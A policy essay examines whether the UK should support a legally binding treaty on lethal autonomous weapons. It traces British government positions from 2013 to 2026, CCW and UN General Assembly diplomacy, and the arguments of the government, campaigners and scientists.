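# Should the UK back a legally binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons?

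## The question and how the British position has changed since 2013

A lethal autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross, the Geneva body that acts as guardian of the laws of war, uses nearly the same definition but refers to applying force rather than attacking. After someone switches the weapon on, its sensors scan the surroundings, and it fires when a reading matches a target profile, a stored description of the kind of thing to hit, such as the radar signature of an incoming missile or the heat and outline of a tank. The person who switched it on may not know which tank it will hit, when it will fire, or whether the object that matched the profile was a tank.

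States have not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, and the term covers a wide range of machines. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a briefing paper from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs (Creutz, 2026), sorts them by how much control a human keeps. A human "in the loop" must approve each use of lethal force, a human "on the loop" watches and can step in, and a human "out of the loop" cannot intervene once the system is running. AI often helps with targeting, but a weapon that follows a fixed sequence of rules can be autonomous without it. Some missile-defence systems have worked roughly this way for decades. It is far less clear whether a fully autonomous weapon has yet hunted and killed people. Creutz cites the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, which allegedly did so in Libya in 2020, and adds that states and manufacturers seem unwilling to say whether such cases count.

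International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in war, already applies to autonomous weapons. It gives attackers three main duties. They must distinguish civilians from combatants and direct attacks only at military targets. They must hold back if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military gain. And they must take precautions by checking the target, choosing weapons and timing to spare civilians, and calling the attack off if the facts turn out to be different. These duties depend on judgement about a particular place at a particular time, and the user of an autonomous weapon has to exercise that judgement before the target has appeared. Britain and its critics agree that IHL binds whoever uses such a weapon, but they disagree over whether states need new law as well.

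States have argued about this mostly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 UN treaty against weapons that cause needless suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. Its parties add protocols for particular kinds of weapon, and they have used one to ban blinding lasers pre-emptively. They began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and set up a Group of Governmental Experts (the expert group), open to every party, in 2016. The group works by consensus, which means it can decide something only if no state objects. As Creutz points out, a single great power can therefore block what the rest want.

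The consensus rule matters more than it used to because the majority on the other side has become large. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), produced by the monitoring arm of the international Stop Killer Robots campaign, counts 130 states that have expressed general support for a legally binding instrument. By September 2026, 76 states were ready to open negotiations on the text that the expert group had developed under its Dutch chair. Seventy of those states belong to the CCW and make up more than half of its parties, but they cannot open negotiations there without consensus.

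In these talks, "instrument" can mean either a binding treaty or a non-binding measure. A treaty creates new legal duties, but only for the states that join it. It could be another CCW protocol or a separate agreement negotiated elsewhere. A non-binding measure could be a political declaration, a set of guidelines or an agreed statement of how existing law applies. A state that goes back on such a measure may damage its reputation, but it breaks no new law. Many governments now favour a "two-tier" approach, which would prohibit weapons that cannot be used in line with IHL and regulate the others. This approach doesn't settle whether the agreement would be legally binding, so two governments can both endorse it and still disagree about a treaty.

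### From "human control" to "context-appropriate human involvement"

In 2013 Christof Heyns, a UN human-rights investigator, asked states to stop developing, testing and deploying what he called lethal autonomous robots until they had discussed the matter internationally. Nia Griffith, a Labour MP, raised the subject in the House of Commons that June. Alistair Burt, then a Foreign Office minister, replied that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any, and that its weapons would always operate under human control. He also said existing law was sufficient, and the government did not support a ban.

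The first ministerial position combined a promise about British conduct with a refusal of new international law. The refusal barely changed for nine years. In April 2015 the Foreign Office told the Guardian that it saw no need for a prohibition because international humanitarian law already regulated the area. In March 2019 the same newspaper listed Britain with the United States and Russia among the states resisting a ban at the Geneva talks. Both times the proposal was for a pre-emptive ban, which states would agree before the weapons came into general use.

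The promise was narrower than it sounded, because the official British definition of full autonomy required a system "capable of understanding higher level command intent". UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons*, a reaction from the British branch of Stop Killer Robots, called that definition close to science fiction. The criticism has some merit, because nobody knows how to build such a system, so the government risked little by promising not to.

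The government's wording began to shift in November 2021. On 1 November, in the House of Lords, Lord Coaker asked ministers on behalf of the Labour opposition for an unequivocal commitment that there would "always be human oversight when it comes to AI". *UK Stop Killer Robots*, a log of parliamentary activity kept by UNA-UK, describes the position the government gave that month as "more ambiguous" than its earlier one. UNA-UK, a charity that promotes the work of the United Nations, coordinates the British campaign and so is hardly neutral, but the policy that followed supports its description. On 23 November Lord Browne, a former Defence Secretary, proposed an amendment to the Armed Forces Bill that would have obliged the government to review what AI in weapons meant for British forces and what Britain was doing internationally to regulate such weapons. The amendment did not go through and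 the government's position on a treaty did not change, but the minister agreed to keep talking to parliamentarians and campaigners.

The Ministry of Defence restated its position in full in June 2022, in an annex to *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the policy paper it published alongside its Defence AI Strategy. It wrote that systems that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement" would be unacceptable. The government has used this standard since, and under it the type and timing of human involvement vary with the weapon and its use. The ministry also dropped the old language about command intent and accepted that ethical principles, as well as law, help determine which systems are acceptable. It said that human authority, responsibility and accountability would always be present when British forces used force.

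This improved on the 2013 position because the category of weapon that the government called unacceptable was no longer imaginary. But the commitment to human control was weaker. "Always under human control" had become "involved, to a degree that suits the context", and nobody outside the ministry could say what degree that was. The policy paper described human supervision as, in some circumstances, "an unnecessary and inappropriate constraint on operational performance". When the Bishop of Oxford asked about this in the Lords, ministers replied that people can also exercise control by setting a system's operating parameters in advance.

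That reply is not very controversial by itself, since UNA-UK and the Red Cross also count limits on the time and area of operation, and on the types of target, as forms of human control. UNA-UK complained that the annex contained no such limits, so the phrase "could mean almost anything". Ministers also did not give the bishop the assurance he wanted, that a human would be supervising at the moment of any decision to kill, or say whether weapons aimed at people, as opposed to missiles or vehicles, raised a special problem. When asked how they would add detail to the standard, they answered that they were still exploring how to do it, so by their own account the critics were right in 2022 that it still lacked detail. They did add that the results of weapons reviews, the legal checks that new weapons must pass, would feed into the instructions for using each system.

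The government still opposed a new treaty, as it had in 2013. The bishop also asked whether Britain would support an international legal instrument with prohibitions and regulations, and the government said no, because IHL already provided a "framework for regulation". UNA-UK noted that Britain was then among the states refusing even to give the CCW a mandate to work on a new protocol.

That last refusal softened in 2023. In March Britain joined the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland and South Korea in submitting "draft articles" on autonomous weapons to the expert group. The title sounds like a treaty, but by the American account the purpose was to clarify how IHL applies and to set out measures for carrying it out. UNA-UK had predicted something of the sort the year before, when it expected Britain to attach itself to American initiatives for non-binding measures. Later in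 2023 Britain joined the consensus on a stronger mandate for the expert group, to work out "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". A treaty was now a possible result of talks that Britain officially supported, and so was a declaration with no legal force. (A House of Lords committee that reported in December 2023 used the same elastic noun, asking for an "effective international instrument".)

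### Labour's answers

Labour took office in July 2024. On 10 October Lord Browne asked whether the new government supported an international treaty on autonomous weapons. Lord Coaker, who had pressed the Conservatives for an unequivocal commitment three years earlier, replied as a minister on 23 October without saying yes or no. He said that Britain had joined the 2023 consensus and "remains committed to working constructively and proactively to fulfil that mandate" (UK Defence Journal, 2024).

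A year later, the Foreign Office was asked more specifically whether it supported negotiations for a treaty in 2027. Stephen Doughty, a minister there, replied on 13 November 2025. His full answer is in *Autonomous Weapons* (2025) on Parallel Parliament, a site that republishes parliamentary business. Doughty wrote that the CCW and its expert group are the right forum because they are "inclusive, expert and consensus based" and their conclusions will therefore have the most effect. He said Britain wants to "encourage agreement on appropriate norms and standards" and continues to support the 2023 mandate. He did not mention 2027 or give a view on a treaty.

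The wording of the British position has changed since 2022, but the two Labour answers give little sign of a deeper change. The Conservatives had explicitly rejected a legal instrument, and neither Labour answer repeats that rejection. A minister could therefore accept a treaty later without an embarrassing reversal. Labour's position is also compatible with never accepting one, since Doughty prefers a forum in which any single objector can block a treaty. Britain is still active in the talks, and Automated Decision Research counted it among the 26 most active countries at the expert group's March 2026 session.

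### The votes in New York

Alongside the Geneva talks, the UN General Assembly has considered a resolution on autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023, with Austria as the main sponsor. States vote first in the First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every UN member, and then in the full Assembly. The totals below list votes for, votes against and abstentions, in that order. They come from *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2023* (2023), by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, and from the group's tables for 2024 and 2025.

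| Year | First Committee | General Assembly | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Voted for in committee, with no explanation of vote |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Not among the three Assembly votes against |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Delivered a joint explanation of vote for a group of states |

The evidence of how Britain voted is firmest for 2023. The United Nations' *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023), the official record, lists Britain as voting for the resolution as a whole and, in separate votes, for each of its four operative paragraphs. In 2024, according to Creutz, only Russia, Belarus and North Korea opposed the resolution in the Assembly, so Britain did not vote against it there but may have abstained. The joint explanation of 2025 does not show how Britain voted that year, because states explain votes for and against as well as abstentions. The committee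 voted again in October 2026, and Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives the number in favour. Britain probably voted in favour, given the size of the majority and its 2023 vote, but this is an inference because the total does not identify how each state voted.

Even a certain yes vote would be weak evidence that Britain supports a treaty, because General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations and these have asked for little. In 2023 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to produce a report and, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*, to collect views from international organisations, scientists, industry and civil society. The 2024 resolution set up talks in New York, the first open to all states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the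 UN General Assembly* (2024). Ninety-six states attended them in May 2025. That autumn's resolution urged the CCW's parties to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation", but it mandated no further talks in New York. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) called it "extremely disappointing" that the text did not reflect the majority's wish to launch treaty negotiations. Co-sponsoring the resolution would have been a stronger signal than voting for it, but Britain was not a co-sponsor.

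The speeches of November 2023 show more clearly than the texts that the governments voting yes did not all want to start negotiating a treaty. Argentina voted yes and reminded the committee that it had helped to propose a binding protocol. The United States also voted yes, but said that the time was not right to begin negotiating a binding instrument, that it opposed any parallel process outside the CCW, and that the draft articles it had written with Britain and five others were the best way forward. Russia opposed a treaty too, but voted no.

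Separate votes on single paragraphs also show that some governments will vote for a resolution while withholding support from part of it. When the committee passed the whole resolution in 2024, 16 states opposed it or abstained, but 24 did so on one operative paragraph.

Britain's reasons in 2023 are less clear. Seventeen delegations explained their votes that year, including five of the seven states behind the draft articles, but Britain and Canada did not. Britain's co-authorship of the articles and the refusals of 2022 suggest that its view was close to the American one, but the American speech was not a statement of Britain's position.

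In December 2026 the British government still relies on existing law and non-binding measures. It supports CCW work on an instrument but has not committed itself to a binding treaty. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the CCW's Review Conference in November left open whether any future measures would be legally binding, so the government has not had to decide whether to back a treaty.

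## The government's case for existing law and non-binding measures

*The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (UK Government, 2024) explains why the Ministry of Defence rejects a treaty. It replies to the committee that had asked for an international instrument. In the same year, Britain sent the UN Secretary-General a four-page paper, *Input to UN Secretary-General's Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*. These papers, with some ministerial letters and speeches, contain five arguments. They are best considered separately, because someone can accept several of them and still want a treaty.

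### No gap in the law

International humanitarian law governs how people fight, whatever weapons they use. A commander who shells a city blindly breaks the same rule as one who sends in a drone that can't tell an ambulance from an army truck. The government calls the law "technologically-agnostic" and concludes that autonomy in weapons creates no gap in it. It also points to two duties in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions that apply before anyone fires. Article 36 requires states to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful, and Article 82 requires them to make legal advisers available to commanders.

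Critics argue that autonomous weapons create a gap in accountability. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the expert group, summarised their worry in a Reuters story that ThePrint carried in March 2026 by saying that IHL places obligations on states and individuals, and a machine is neither. The government agrees that a machine cannot hold a legal duty, but argues that nobody can therefore transfer one to it. The state remains responsible for unlawful attacks, and commanders and operators remain answerable under criminal law.

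Both sides accept that IHL applies, but they face a harder question about whether it is precise enough for a commander to use. The duty to take precautions does not specify how long a weapon may search for targets, or over how wide an area, before the judgement of the person who launched it is out of date. Britain partly concedes that more detail is needed, because it has asked the expert group to write an authoritative statement of how IHL applies and to work out what human involvement means in different settings. States could supply that detail in guidance as easily as in a treaty, so the need for it does not favour either option.

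Russia makes the same argument. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, its delegate said that IHL applied in full, that he saw no convincing case for further restrictions, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). Russia's position shows that a government can accept the British argument in full and still commit itself to very little, though this doesn't make the argument wrong.

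### Human involvement across a system's whole life

The ministry's second argument, set out in the UK Government response, is that people shape a weapon's behaviour at many points. Before use, they test the system, assess its risks and train its operators. During use, they set its parameters, follow targeting procedures and monitor what it does. Afterwards, they investigate and update it. A rule about a single moment, such as a requirement that someone approve every shot, would not cover most of this control.

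It would also treat very different situations alike. The ministry's examples are an engagement at sea and a high-speed air-defence system, either of which might justify more autonomy than a crowded city would. In a Lords debate that April, the Earl of Minto, a defence minister, said that the key safeguard was "not a definition or document" but human involvement throughout the life cycle, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report* (2024).

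The government anticipated the worry that spreading responsibility over so many people would leave none of them responsible. The United Kingdom submission denies that the life-cycle approach moves a commander's accountability to developers. It says developers must build to a specification that lets the user rely on the system, and once the weapon is in the field, its trained operators and their commanders are accountable for what it does.

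By 2024 the government had adopted the campaigners' phrase "meaningful human control", the standard under which people must keep real control over each use of force. It now expects context-appropriate human involvement to produce that control. Its wording is therefore closer to the campaigners' than it was in 2022, but it still judges whether control is sufficient by Britain's own policies and ethical principles, as well as its obligations under IHL.

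This is a good argument against requiring human approval for every shot, since a missile-defence system that waited for approval might fire too late. It is weaker against limits on where a weapon may operate, for how long and against what, because people set those in advance. A life-cycle approach also doesn't have to be voluntary. ThePrint reported that the draft text under discussion in Geneva in March 2026 called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", which is close to the British formula. States could put those words in a binding protocol or a non-binding declaration.

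### Autonomy as a way to protect civilians

Before the Geneva talks of November 2021, British campaigners wrote to the Defence Secretary asking for a treaty. The ministry replied that new technology could help forces comply with international humanitarian law and so protect people who are not fighting. It said a binding instrument that hampered the legitimate development of such technology would be "counterproductive". UNA-UK published the passage and asked for any research the government had done on how a treaty would affect technology that protects civilians.

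In its later submission, the United Kingdom argues that autonomous systems can improve the evidence, analysis and timeliness of decisions, and that better decisions mean fewer mistakes about whom to attack. It cites no trial or battlefield record. In the Lords debate, Minto mentioned bomb and mine disposal, and strikes accurate enough to avoid collateral damage, a point he credited to Lord Houghton, a former head of the armed forces.

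Most of these benefits don't depend on a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself. Software can give a commander better evidence while leaving the decision to the commander, and mine-clearing robots don't attack anyone. A treaty confined to lethal autonomous weapons could leave these uses unrestricted. To support its argument, the government would need cases in which civilians are safer because no human intervenes between activation and attack. Defence against incoming missiles is a plausible example, since a faster response helps protect the people under the missile. The claim may one day prove true of strikes in towns, but the government gives no evidence for it in the letter or the submission.

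The argument that a treaty would hamper protective technology holds only if the treaty is badly drafted. Campaigners reply that a ban need not stop such technology, but whether they are right depends on the treaty's wording.

### What adversaries would do with a treaty

The ministry argues that hostile states would exploit new law. The UK Government response says that potential adversaries have not made Britain's commitments and are unlikely to behave as responsibly. The ministry expects them to use "international pressure and legal instruments" to hold back legitimate research while they pursue unsafe uses of their own. With Russia fighting in Ukraine, it thought this was the worst possible time to take that risk. Minto said in April 2024 that agreeing an instrument swiftly would be "a gift to our adversaries".

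There are two separate fears in this. One is about cheating: Britain would keep its word and an enemy would not, so British troops would face weapons they could not answer in kind. The other is about the negotiations. Once states had agreed on a definition, a hostile government could press for a ban on everything that fitted it, including a system whose autonomous functions Britain had disabled. (The ministry gives this as a reason for refusing to adopt a definition at all.)

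The fear that other states would cheat is reasonable, but how much it matters depends on what Britain would give up under a treaty. Britain already says that it will never use weapons without context-appropriate human involvement, and that IHL already prohibits irresponsible uses. If both statements are true, a treaty that prohibited only those things would not take away anything British forces planned to have. They could lose capabilities if the treaty went further than Britain's own promises, or if loose wording covered lawful systems. These risks are serious because the defence ministry cannot predict the final text, but they are also reasons for Britain to take part in drafting it.

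The second fear is hard to reconcile with British support for consensus. In the CCW, Britain can block any text that an adversary has distorted. It would lose that veto in a separate process, although it could still refuse to join the resulting treaty.

Russia's behaviour doesn't fit the theory very well either. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting, Russia led the resistance to a negotiating mandate in November 2026 and stalled from the opening day. That is surprising if a treaty would benefit Russia. China and Iran fit better, because the same report lists them among the states that supported a new protocol or were willing to have one.

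Labour may have dropped this argument. It does not appear in the Foreign Office's parliamentary answer of November 2025, the working paper Britain submitted to the CCW that month, or the British statement at the September 2026 meeting. However, these are short diplomatic texts, and a government would be unlikely to use them to accuse its negotiating partners of cheating.

### Why Geneva

Britain wants any rules to cover the countries that are developing autonomous weapons or are likely to, so it concludes that those countries must negotiate them. The CCW includes the main military powers. In its submission, the government therefore calls the CCW's consensus rule "crucial", though many supporters of a treaty see it as an obstacle.

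The expert group gave this view some support in 2026. On 4 September, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, it adopted a set of elements for an instrument by consensus. Russia, China and Britain all welcomed the result. The elements, as In den Bosch described them to the preparatory meeting, characterise lethal autonomous weapons, affirm that IHL applies, require human judgement and control, and list measures to reduce risk and preserve accountability. A separate group of sympathetic states could have written something stronger, but probably without Russia's agreement.

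Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had forced late changes and the deletion of important paragraphs before consensus was reached. In its working paper, the United Kingdom (2025) regretted that the CCW's annual meeting had dealt only with administrative and procedural matters. It still thought the convention was the best place for further work and wanted to build on the expert group's draft.

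But a preference for the CCW cannot explain why Britain has not backed a treaty, because many states have proposed negotiating one there. In September 2025, 42 CCW members, including France, Germany and 12 other NATO states, declared the draft elements ready for formal negotiation. Britain was not one of them, as the campaign group Article 36 pointed out in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*.

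Much the same happened on 22 October 2026, when an Irish-led coalition of 50 states asked the CCW's Review Conference for a strict negotiating mandate. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), again summarising the Guardian, reports that under the plan an expert group would meet in Geneva for 25 days over three sessions in 2027 and submit a draft protocol to that year's annual meeting. Britain did not join France, Germany and Italy in backing the plan, although it used the forum and decision rule the British government had chosen.

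The Associated Press reported that the conference ended on 21 November with a weaker mandate, under which states will "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The Guardian listed Britain among the countries that resisted being bound by a new law and argued for a non-binding agreement. The list may not be fully reliable, because it also includes France and Germany, which had asked for a negotiating mandate a month earlier. Britain's inclusion, however, is consistent with the government's refusal to join the two statements.

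Britain has changed its position on negotiating outside the CCW before. As UNA-UK reminded the ministry, Britain at first disagreed with moving the talks on landmines and cluster munitions out of the CCW, but later joined both processes and both treaties. In its 2025 paper, Britain urged other states to join the treaties too.

### What Britain offers instead

Britain's working papers of 2018 and 2020 set out the life-cycle approach for the expert group. They identify the points at which people can exercise control, from a weapon's design to its use, but do not commit anyone to exercising it.

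The draft articles of March 2023, which Britain co-sponsored, are more ambitious. One heading concerns weapons that "by their nature" cannot be used in accordance with IHL. So Britain accepts that some autonomous weapons are already unlawful and that states should prevent them from coming into use. Other articles propose measures to ensure accountability. This is in outline the two-tier approach that many supporters of a treaty favour, except that the sponsors derive both tiers from existing law.

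The sponsors submitted the articles again in 2025. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists 11 sponsoring states, of which Czechia, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania were new. Support had grown, mostly among states on or near Russia's border, but the articles were still a proposal after two years. Non-binding texts also need consensus in the CCW, so making a text non-binding does not guarantee quick agreement.

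The draft articles make the "no gap" argument harder to use against a treaty. If they only restate existing law, Britain could accept them in binding form without taking on new restrictions. If making them binding would restrict British forces, then they add something that IHL lacks. A government lawyer could fairly answer that even a faithful restatement creates new wording to argue over, which courts or rival states might read more broadly than intended. That risk is real, but much smaller than the risk of giving an enemy an advantage.

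In May 2023 Britain joined 51 other states in a statement with a similar message. It acknowledged that IHL automatically prohibits some weapons, and it called for humans to be involved at an appropriate level throughout a system's life and to remain responsible. Its main value was political, because it showed how many governments would publicly support this much.

Britain's proposed authoritative statement of IHL would be more useful in practice. It would collect the rules relevant to autonomous weapons, explain how they apply and add agreed best practice. A military lawyer could use it to advise a commander, and other governments could cite it when a state departed from it. In its submission, Britain also asks the expert group for norms on how humans and machines should work together, and for technical and governance standards. In October 2024, the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence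 published a voluntary report on how the United Kingdom implements IHL, which covered autonomous weapons for the first time.

Outside the CCW, Britain has supported broader statements about military AI. The ministry says it played a prominent role at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, held in The Hague in February 2023 with representatives of 100 countries. It helped to develop NATO's AI strategy and belongs to the AI Partnership for Defense, a group of 16 like-minded countries. It also says the principles of the Bletchley Declaration, which came out of Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023, fit well with its own approach to AI in defence. These initiatives can shape how allies buy and test their systems. Britain's test for a treaty is that the rules should cover every country likely to build the weapons. NATO and the 16-country partnership don't meet that test,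 because neither includes Russia or China.

The government argues that non-binding norms help to identify irresponsible uses of military AI, attribute them and hold the users to account. An agreed statement of these norms would make violations of international humanitarian law easier to demonstrate. It would also be the only standard available for uses that are lawful but unsafe or unethical. A state that ignored it in those cases would face criticism and perhaps diplomatic pressure, but no legal claim.

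### The money behind military AI

The ministry buys this technology as well as regulating it. Minto told the Lords that it had tripled its investment in AI-specific research over three years, to more than £54 million in the latest financial year. He said that wider spending, outside pure research, was probably nearer £400 million, and that about 250 projects were under way or about to start. These figures cover AI in defence generally, much of which has nothing to do with autonomous weapons. The ministry had warned two months earlier that authoritative totals were extremely hard to produce, because AI is usually one component of a larger system.

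Companies that supply autonomous weapons have a commercial interest in rules that leave the market open. They also help to shape policy. The Defence AI Centre brings officials together with industry and academia, and the ministry's ethics panel has included industry experts alongside critics. Some of the people the government consults therefore stand to earn money from the "legitimate" research it warns a treaty could harm, though this does not show that suppliers wrote the British position.

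## The case for a binding treaty, and what the Lords committee asked for

The treaty that campaigners want would leave many autonomous weapons in service. Stop Killer Robots' *Our policies* covers any weapon that applies force because its sensors have detected something, rather than because a person has just ordered it to. The treaty would ban two kinds of these weapons and set rules for the rest.

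### The proposed treaty

One ban would cover weapons that nobody can use with meaningful human control. The campaign's examples are weapons whose users cannot limit where or for how long they operate, and weapons that could change their own mission without a person's approval, for instance by switching to another type of target. In April 2023, Verity Coyle of Amnesty International, a member of the campaign, called for a broader ban on any system whose effects its users cannot adequately predict, control or explain (House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023).

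The other ban would cover weapons that target people, even if someone controls them properly. A sentry gun that fires at anything with a human outline would be illegal however well its owners had tested it and fenced off the area. This ban would go well beyond IHL, under which enemy soldiers are lawful targets unless they have surrendered or are out of action. It would also go beyond the draft the expert group was discussing in September 2026. Bonnie Docherty asked for this ban in the Human Rights Watch statement to the *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), but said it could wait for negotiations.

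All other autonomous weapons would come under what the campaign calls positive obligations. Users would have to understand how the weapon works, and the setting they are sending it into, well enough to predict what it will do. The September draft had more detail, which Docherty urged states to keep, including limits on the time, area, type of target and number of engagements, a rule that only a human may change the targets, and a means of switching the weapon off. Britain should find these obligations the easiest part to accept, because ministers already say that people can control a system by setting its limits in advance.

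When Coyle gave evidence, Lord Hamilton, a former Conservative defence minister, asked whether she would scrap Phalanx, a gun on Royal Navy ships that can identify and fire at incoming missiles and aircraft with no human intervention. Coyle called for a complete ban on autonomous weapons that can target human beings, and said that Phalanx was a different use of weaponry. Hamilton pointed out that an attacking aircraft would have a person in it. She then said that missile control systems were already in place and operated under IHL, but when the chair pressed her, she said she would ban the system "if it is targeting humans".

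The campaign's policy refers to sensors that target people, and Phalanx detects fast-moving objects, so the ban probably would not cover it. But tanks and aircraft have crews, and if the treaty were unclear about how it treated them as targets, the Ministry of Defence would have a reasonable ground for refusing to sign.

### Why campaigners think existing law is not enough

The campaigners' main legal argument is that IHL's duties require human judgement. According to UNA-UK, Docherty told a Westminster meeting after the 2025 Strategic Defence Review that machines lack the judgement needed to apply distinction, proportionality and precaution. The government would agree that a machine cannot hold these duties, but the two sides disagree about whether it is enough for a person to exercise judgement hours before an attack, when setting the weapon's limits.

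States can answer that question differently in good faith. Suppose a commander approves a target profile for tanks and launches a weapon that will search a valley for six hours. One government's lawyers may say that the commander took the required precautions when approving the profile, while another's may say that each tank needs a new assessment. UNA-UK's *Killer robots* criticises the British position for ignoring such differences. According to UNA-UK, Alexi Drew of the Red Cross told Parliament in February 2025 that there is no gap in the law itself but a significant gap in its interpretation, which has led to permissive uses.

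In Drew's version, the government is right about its central claim, that IHL already covers these weapons. This makes the case for binding rules harder to prove, because agreed guidance could also settle how IHL is interpreted. Stop Killer Robots' *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2024) calls a legally binding instrument "the only effective way" to start addressing the problem, which seems too strong. The better argument is that a state remains free to prefer its own reading to the guidance, but gives up that freedom once it ratifies a six-hour limit.

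Campaigners also worry about who answers for an unlawful death. Mariarosaria Taddeo, an Oxford philosopher who gave evidence alongside Coyle, told the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee that we hold people responsible by tracing an outcome back to what they intended. We can't do this if a system behaves in a way that neither its designers nor its user foresaw. The designers may also be a large and changing group of engineers, none of whom built the whole system.

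The government answers that trained operators and their commanders remain accountable. This identifies who will be held to account but doesn't fully meet Taddeo's objection that the person named may have done nothing wrong. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so a commander who followed every procedure would probably escape conviction, though the state would still be responsible for the attack. A treaty would help in some of these cases. If it limited how long and how far a weapon could search, a prosecutor could show that a commander had broken the limit. It would help much less where everyone obeyed the rules and the weapon still killed the wrong people.

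The dignity argument applies even to weapons that make no mistakes. In the campaign's view, a weapon that processes people through sensors reduces them to objects, which wrongs a soldier as much as a civilian. Coyle linked this idea to the Martens clause, a long-standing provision of IHL under which the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience protect people even where no treaty covers the case.

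A sceptic can reply that an artillery shell fired at a map reference does not recognise anyone's humanity either. The campaigners' best answer is that somebody chose to fire the shell at that place and time, while the user of an autonomous weapon may never know that a particular person was there. On this view, the wrong is that nobody decided on this death. Some people will find that decisive and others will care only about how many civilians die, and testing the weapons cannot settle that disagreement.

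In 2013, campaigners wanted a ban before autonomous weapons existed. In Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty* (2026), a programme director at Amnesty described the weapons as "no longer a hypothetical future threat". This makes rules more urgent but also harder to agree, since armies are less willing to give up weapons they have started to use.

### The case put to Labour

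Within weeks of the July 2024 election, Article 36 tailored its case for a treaty to the new government's priorities. Minor (2024), in *Why the new UK government should support a treaty on autonomous weapons*, pointed out that Labour had promised to put the international rule of law at the centre of its foreign policy. John Healey, the new Defence Secretary, had also promised in opposition in 2021 to lead moves at the UN towards new arms controls and rules of conflict for "space, cyber and AI". He did not mention autonomous weapons, but a treaty on them would be an obvious way to keep his promise.

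Minor's more practical argument was that Britain could back a binding instrument without leaving its usual partners, since Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand already supported one. It could also build new partnerships in Latin America, the Caribbean and West Africa, where regional groups had committed themselves to negotiating new law. Britain would have something to contribute because it had already helped to write down some elements of human control. Minor wanted ministers to stop describing a treaty as a threat to defence interests, arguing that such language weakens respect for international law in general.

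She also asked Britain to stop waiting for the CCW and negotiate through the UN General Assembly with whichever states were willing. This was probably the hardest request for the government to accept, because it wants the main military powers to take part in any negotiations. Minor replied that without new law, armies would set the standard by what they did, in a race to the bottom for military advantage.

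Keir Starmer gave campaigners some encouragement that September, when he told the General Assembly that AI was being put to military use "without agreed rules" and that Britain would lead again. Article 36 later contrasted the speech with his ministers' silence about negotiations. UNA-UK, however, saw early signs of a shift in February 2025. It told ministers that the treaty would be a framework for developing these weapons within agreed norms, not an outright ban, and that Britain's position was already very close to the Red Cross's. It also appealed to Britain's record on landmines and cluster munitions.

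Article 36 and UNA-UK were not independent voices, since both had seats on the steering committee of the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, as the signatures on a letter to the government show (Cole, Donaldson and colleagues, 2022). The other signatories came from Amnesty International UK, Drone Wars and the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom.

### What the scientists argued

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, began warning about autonomous weapons in the late 2000s and helped to found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009. He and the committee's other scientists and philosophers argued that machines could not reliably make the distinctions that IHL requires. A sensor may detect a human shape, but the shape does not show whether the person is a civilian. The law defines civilians largely by exclusion, as people who do not belong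 to the fighting forces, so programmers have no pattern to encode. Soldiers can use context and common sense to recognise that a boy with a rifle is herding goats, or that a man on the ground is too badly hurt to fight.

Proportionality is harder still. Sharkey accepted that software could help choose a smaller bomb or a better angle to reduce harm to people nearby. But he denied that it could decide whether the remaining harm was worth the military gain, because there is no common unit for measuring both.

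Earl Attlee, a Conservative who supported the government's position, gave the Lords a good example of the problem in April 2024 (Hansard, 2024). He described a drone that finds an enemy armoured unit parked tightly in the open, without camouflage, while its crews sit around campfires a few hundred metres away. An officer who had read in that morning's intelligence summary that enemy units were losing cohesion would recognise that these men had given up, but the drone might detect only the tanks.

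Later technology has weakened part of this case. Image-recognition software identifies vehicles and people far better than it did in 2009, so arguments based on poor image recognition are now much weaker. The argument about context is also somewhat weaker, since a current AI model could read the same intelligence summary as Attlee's officer and might well reach the same conclusion. Testing would have to establish whether it could do so reliably with its communications jammed and an enemy trying to fool it. Sharkey's point about proportionality has weakened the least, because it concerns a judgement of value. Even if a machine produced an answer, someone would still have to decide how much a civilian life should count.

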